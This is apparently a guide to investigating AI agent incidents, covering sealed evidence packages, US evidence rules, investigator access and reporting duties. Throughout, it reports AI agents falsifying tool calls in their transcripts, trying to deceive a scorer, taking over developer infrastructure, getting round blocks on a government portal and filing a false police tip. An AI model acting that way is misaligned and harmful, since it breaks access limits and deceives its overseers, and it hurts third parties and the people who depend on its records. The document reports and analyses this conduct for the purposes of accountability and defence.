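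3. Put that final hash in the manifest and have it timestamped.
4. To disclose one line, hand over the line, its salt and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final one.

An investigator can show an insurer one line of a sealed transcript without revealing the rest if each line was combined with a random salt and hashed into a Merkle tree. For a transcript of 1,024 lines, the insurer can use the line, its salt and ten neighbouring hashes to recompute the tree's root hash and check it against the sealed one. Without salts, the insurer could hash likely account numbers until one matched a hidden line. *Agent Flight Recorder* also lets its users disclose single events while the rest stay encrypted.

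Genuine lines can still mislead if the company discloses them selectively. If it disclosed the line in which the agent changed the account but withheld the vague system prompt, the agent would look solely at fault. A redacted copy should therefore mark the position and length of every omission, so that the insurer can ask about it.

### What a court requires

US federal courts have some of the most explicit rules on machine records. These rules show what a careful opponent may ask, even though they would not govern a dispute between a European wholesaler and its insurer. The first two rows of the table come from U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*. The last two come from Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), which explains two rules in force since December 2017.

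| Rule | What the party offering the evidence must provide | Example from the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | Enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims | The IT lead testifies that the file is Tuesday's transcript |
| 901(b)(9), one way to satisfy 901(a) | A description of a process or system, and evidence that it produces an accurate result | An expert explains how the supplier database logs changes |
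| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certificate that an electronic system produces an accurate result | The database administrator certifies the change log |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's written certificate that a copy matches, by a method such as a hash | The IT lead certifies the copy of the transcript |

With a certificate under Rule 902(13) or 902(14), a party can authenticate a file without bringing a witness to court. The party must give written notice beforehand and let the opponent inspect the certificate and the exhibit. If the opponent raises a genuine dispute, the witness may still have to appear. According to Judicature, a speculative possibility of tampering is not enough for an objection.

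The wholesaler would find the database log easier to certify than the transcript, because the agent could not write to the log directly, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls in their transcripts. A 902(14) certificate could still show that the transcript is an exact copy, but not that its contents are true.

Authenticated evidence can still face other objections, such as hearsay. A machine's automatic record is generally not hearsay, because hearsay requires a statement by a person. The clerks' notes of their phone calls to suppliers are statements by people, so the wholesaler would need an exception to the hearsay rule to use them as proof that the calls took place. The business records exception could apply if staff made the notes routinely and at the time of the calls. The attachment's text is less of a problem, because the wholesaler would offer it to show what the agent received,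 not to prove that the supplier had changed banks.

Authorship also needs separate evidence. Judicature describes *United States v. Browne*, in which an appeals court accepted that Facebook's business records could confirm which accounts had exchanged messages and when, but the prosecution needed other evidence to connect one account to the defendant. Similarly, the wholesaler's database can show that svc-accounts made the change but not which agent was using the account.

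Following ISO/IEC 27037, the international guide to handling digital evidence, helps a witness explain how the evidence was collected, but the guide does not set rules for admissibility. Its custody record includes any unavoidable change to the evidence and who was responsible for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that ISO/IEC 27037 and similar standards do not describe model weights, prompts or tool-call traces in detail, so an investigator has to apply the same principles to these kinds of evidence.

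### Proposed Rule 707

US judges have also considered a new rule, 707, for AI output that amounts to expert opinion but that a party offers without an expert witness. Such output would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The rule would probably cover a model's written conclusion that the attachment caused the payments, but not the transcript of the invoice agent's actions.

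The judges' advisory committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to move the rule forward yet (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. According to its notes, a 902(13) certificate establishes authenticity but not reliability. The notes also suggest that courts consider which records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

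The committee heard from outside experts on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. For now, a party that wants to use a model's analysis in a US federal court would do best to have an expert who can explain and defend it.

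## Who may examine the package, and what must be reported?

The wholesaler's insurer, the timber supplier and a data protection authority could each ask to see the package, and each would probably see a different part of it. How much an outsider can conclude depends on what the holder of the evidence agrees to show, which the two sides usually have to negotiate. Reporting laws cover only which incidents a company has to report, to whom and how soon.

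### White-, grey- and black-box access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by the evidence they can reach. Investigators with white-box access have the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. Those with grey-box access have the logs, prompts, retrieval stores and tool-call records of a deployed system, but not the model's internals. Those with black-box access see only inputs, outputs and timing, and have to ask for everything else. A regulator who receives a company's logs therefore moves from black-box to grey-box access.

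In their example, a financial advice firm's assistant promotes a fraudulent product, and each of the three investigating parties has a different kind of access.

| | Model provider (white box) | Firm (grey box) | Regulator (black box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Logs, prompts, customer history, retrieval store, tool calls | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
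| Preserves | Signed copies of the weights and data | A dated copy of the store, hashed logs | Transcripts and version names |
| Finds | A link between the steering and poisoned training examples | The suspicious document alone does not cause the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | Systematic harmful behaviour, with no way to tell whether the model or its inputs caused it |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

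The firm's incident report combines these findings and grades each one separately, which is better than giving the whole report one grade. The "high" grade still needs some care. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for linking behaviour to training data are approximate and hard for outsiders to repeat, so the grade partly reflects trust in the provider. The provider is easier to believe here because it is admitting a fault in its own data. If it had cleared its own model by the same method, the regulator should have wanted someone else to repeat the test.

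Real access is often mixed. An investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the system prompt.

### Six days at OpenAI

When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they could read the agents' raw chains of thought, which customers rarely see, but they could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could ask for data and speak to staff, and nine researchers talked to them in some depth.

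On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misconduct?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out three questions that METR had proposed for such investigations: whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the May message boards and the agents' deeper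 break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

The original plan was for a single visit of two days.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | State of knowledge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 | Full copy | A much better picture, but from a minority of the agents' activity |
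| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Full copy | Nearly all the activity in the agreed period, including falsified tool calls |

On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data. They offered to go ahead without it if their report could describe what was missing, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take too long. Their next draft stated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI then invited them back to see a fuller set. Being allowed to report the gap may have done more to get them the fuller set than asking for broader data did. If the investigation had ended on 31 July, the report would have missed the falsified tool calls.

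OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

According to the report's title page, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This assurance is useful because the investigators saw both the redacted and unredacted versions. But a reader with different questions might need information that the investigators did not. For example, the report's chart of container resets may use counts that the investigators rounded by a method they deliberately do not describe. The chart still shows when the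 resets came in waves, but readers cannot safely use it for calculations.

### The argument over independence

The investigators defend these terms mostly on practical grounds. OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still running, when staff could answer questions and collect data. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised their usage limit for its models tenfold so they could get through the material. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the models. The investigators want other developers to invite outsiders too, and worried that a harsh report might discourage this. They write that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

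That admission also supports the critics. One reader commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's page on the online forum LessWrong, that nobody should call the work independent, because OpenAI had editorial control and could decline to invite the same people next time. The reader praised the investigators and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

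Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, makes a similar comparison in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. She argues that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objects to the investigation's scope, although Redwood's chief scientist was one of the investigators. He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that the collaboration sets an important precedent and that it will use the experience to support future investigations better.

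Shlegeris's objection seems the most serious. The published findings come with a completeness check and a long list of limitations, which is more than most companies offer about their own incidents. But they cover only about a week of an incident that lasted roughly two months, and for the rest the public depends largely on OpenAI. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omits code and the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents, while Hugging Face's report includes specific code and evidence from its systems.

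Later agreements give outsiders broader rights. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of risks and incidents without approval, and Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of material, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Standing access should also help with volatile evidence, because investigators would not have to negotiate terms while logs expire.

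OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

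Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees it speaks to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The right to report a refusal partly answers this objection, because readers at least learn what could not be examined.

### Privilege and trade secrets

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a dispute. US law also protects many documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect litigation, and other countries have their own rules. These protections are one reason a company's lawyers often hire the outside investigators, as OpenAI's lawyers did.

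Privilege covers advice and analysis but not the underlying facts. A transcript that the harness wrote in normal operation does not become privileged when someone emails it to a lawyer. Hiring investigators through a law firm does not always make their report privileged either. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a US court ordered the bank to hand over its security firm's report, largely because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. By contrast, after the retailer Target's 2013 breach, the company ran an ordinary investigation alongside one for its lawyers, and a court let it withhold most of the material from the lawyers' investigation.

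The wholesaler could do something similar on a small scale. It would put the evidence, the timeline and the cause analysis in the package, and keep its lawyer's advice on who should bear the 48,000 euros in a separate file. Claiming privilege over everything would be a mistake, because the company needs to show the findings to its insurer, and sharing them could weaken the privilege claim.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publication destroys the secret, but showing it to an expert or regulator who must keep it confidential normally does not. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to restrict who sees a piece of evidence, but not to withhold it from everyone outside the company.

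Even a justified redaction makes a report harder to check. In November 2026 METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, with many passages removed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the removals. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

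California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has a sensible rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. Developers may remove trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years. The rule does not cover reports of individual incidents, though a company could voluntarily apply it to them.

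### One package, several versions

Different readers need different parts of a package.

| Reader | What the version should contain | What it can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Times, accounts and credentials used, files reached or copied, what to replace or check | Other victims' data, the developer's training methods |
| Regulator | Each finding with its evidence, the list of gaps, corrective steps | Lawyers' advice |
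| Public | What happened, who was affected, what remains unknown, what has changed | Working attack code, credentials, personal data |

The victim's version should go out first, even if it is only a page long, because the victim may still need to replace stolen credentials. In the wholesaler's case, the timber supplier needs the email that impersonated it so that it can check its own mail system and warn its other customers, but it does not need the records of the other 339 suppliers.

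All versions should come from the same sealed package and use the same number for each finding. A version may omit a finding, but it should mark the omission, and it should not reword a finding to make it milder. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. An investigator could label each item in the manifest in a similar way when collecting it, which would make versions for new readers quicker to prepare.

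It also helps if someone who has seen the full text reviews what the public version leaves out. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR had access to non-public evidence and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that reporting incidents like OpenAI's is still voluntary. That is broadly true of US federal law, but California and the EU already have reporting duties, and New York's begin in January.

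| Duty | In force | Trigger | Deadline | Required contents | Does it cover models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (providers of high-risk systems) | Formally since 2 August 2026, in practice probably from 2 December 2027 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No fixed list in the article, and the first report may be incomplete | No, only systems on the EU market |
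| EU AI Act, Article 55 (providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Since 2 August 2025 | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; the code adds the chain of events and the root cause | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 (developers of frontier models) | Since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use | Yes |
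| New York's RAISE Act (large developers of frontier models) | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Much the same as in California | Yes |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 (organisations responsible for personal data) | Since 25 May 2018 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | The nature and size of the breach, likely consequences, remedies and a contact | Yes, the technology makes no difference |

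Article 73 appears to apply already, but only to high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the main rules on those systems, so there is probably little to report under Article 73 yet. One of its requirements is useful for investigators, and a company can adopt it now. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

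The largest gap in the EU's rules is internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model behind most of the attack. The case for applying Article 55 is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released and whose agents also did some of the damage. US states have turned to other powers. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents.

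California's law expressly covers internal use, but its reporting triggers are narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another trigger applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the Hugging Face attack might meet it. But the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive a scorer during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so the public might never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

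Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff triage a possible incident, investigate it and then determine whether any law requires a report. The framework sets no deadlines of its own. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally.

Data-breach law places the reporting duty on the organisation that was responsible for the data, not on the company whose agent took it. None of the five duties clearly requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's agents have broken in. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but a less willing company could have waited.

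For the wholesaler, only the GDPR is likely to matter. Some of its 340 suppliers may be sole traders, whose records are personal data, and the supplier database does not log who reads them. The company learned of the problem on the morning of Friday 13 November, so the 72-hour deadline for notice fell on Monday morning. It could have sent a first notice by then and added details later. If it decides that no notice is necessary, it must still document any breach and its reasons. The case record should therefore state the hour the company became aware and who knew.

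### Late notice in practice

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around repeated blocks on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It reached non-public files and, according to the prime minister, wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI did not know about the breach for much of that time, though Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) describes the delay as a wait of nearly three months to disclose it.

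Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review. The breach therefore went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, and OpenAI took another 10 to 40 days to send the email. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, but shortening the second requires a rule about whom to tell and how soon.

The delay probably broke none of the duties in the table. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and nobody died or was injured. The EU's code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and by that standard OpenAI would have been late even if it had discovered the intrusion on 31 August.

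The email also went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and often received hoaxes. The agency reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days later, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). The prime minister said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols were not good enough.

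On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports that did not appear to mention the Australian case. The framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It can be sensible to delay publication while a flaw remains unfixed, but that does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

How a company classifies an incident can also delay disclosure. In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company had treated it as misalignment,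 whereas it had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security matter. That distinction would make little difference to the wiki's owner. OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, although it had signed the EU's code of practice.

Anthropic was also late to report an incident. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but a more convincing one could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person for those two months. A developer that discovers such an incident should phone someone at the affected organisation, since an unexpected email about a rogue AI agent may well be marked as spam.
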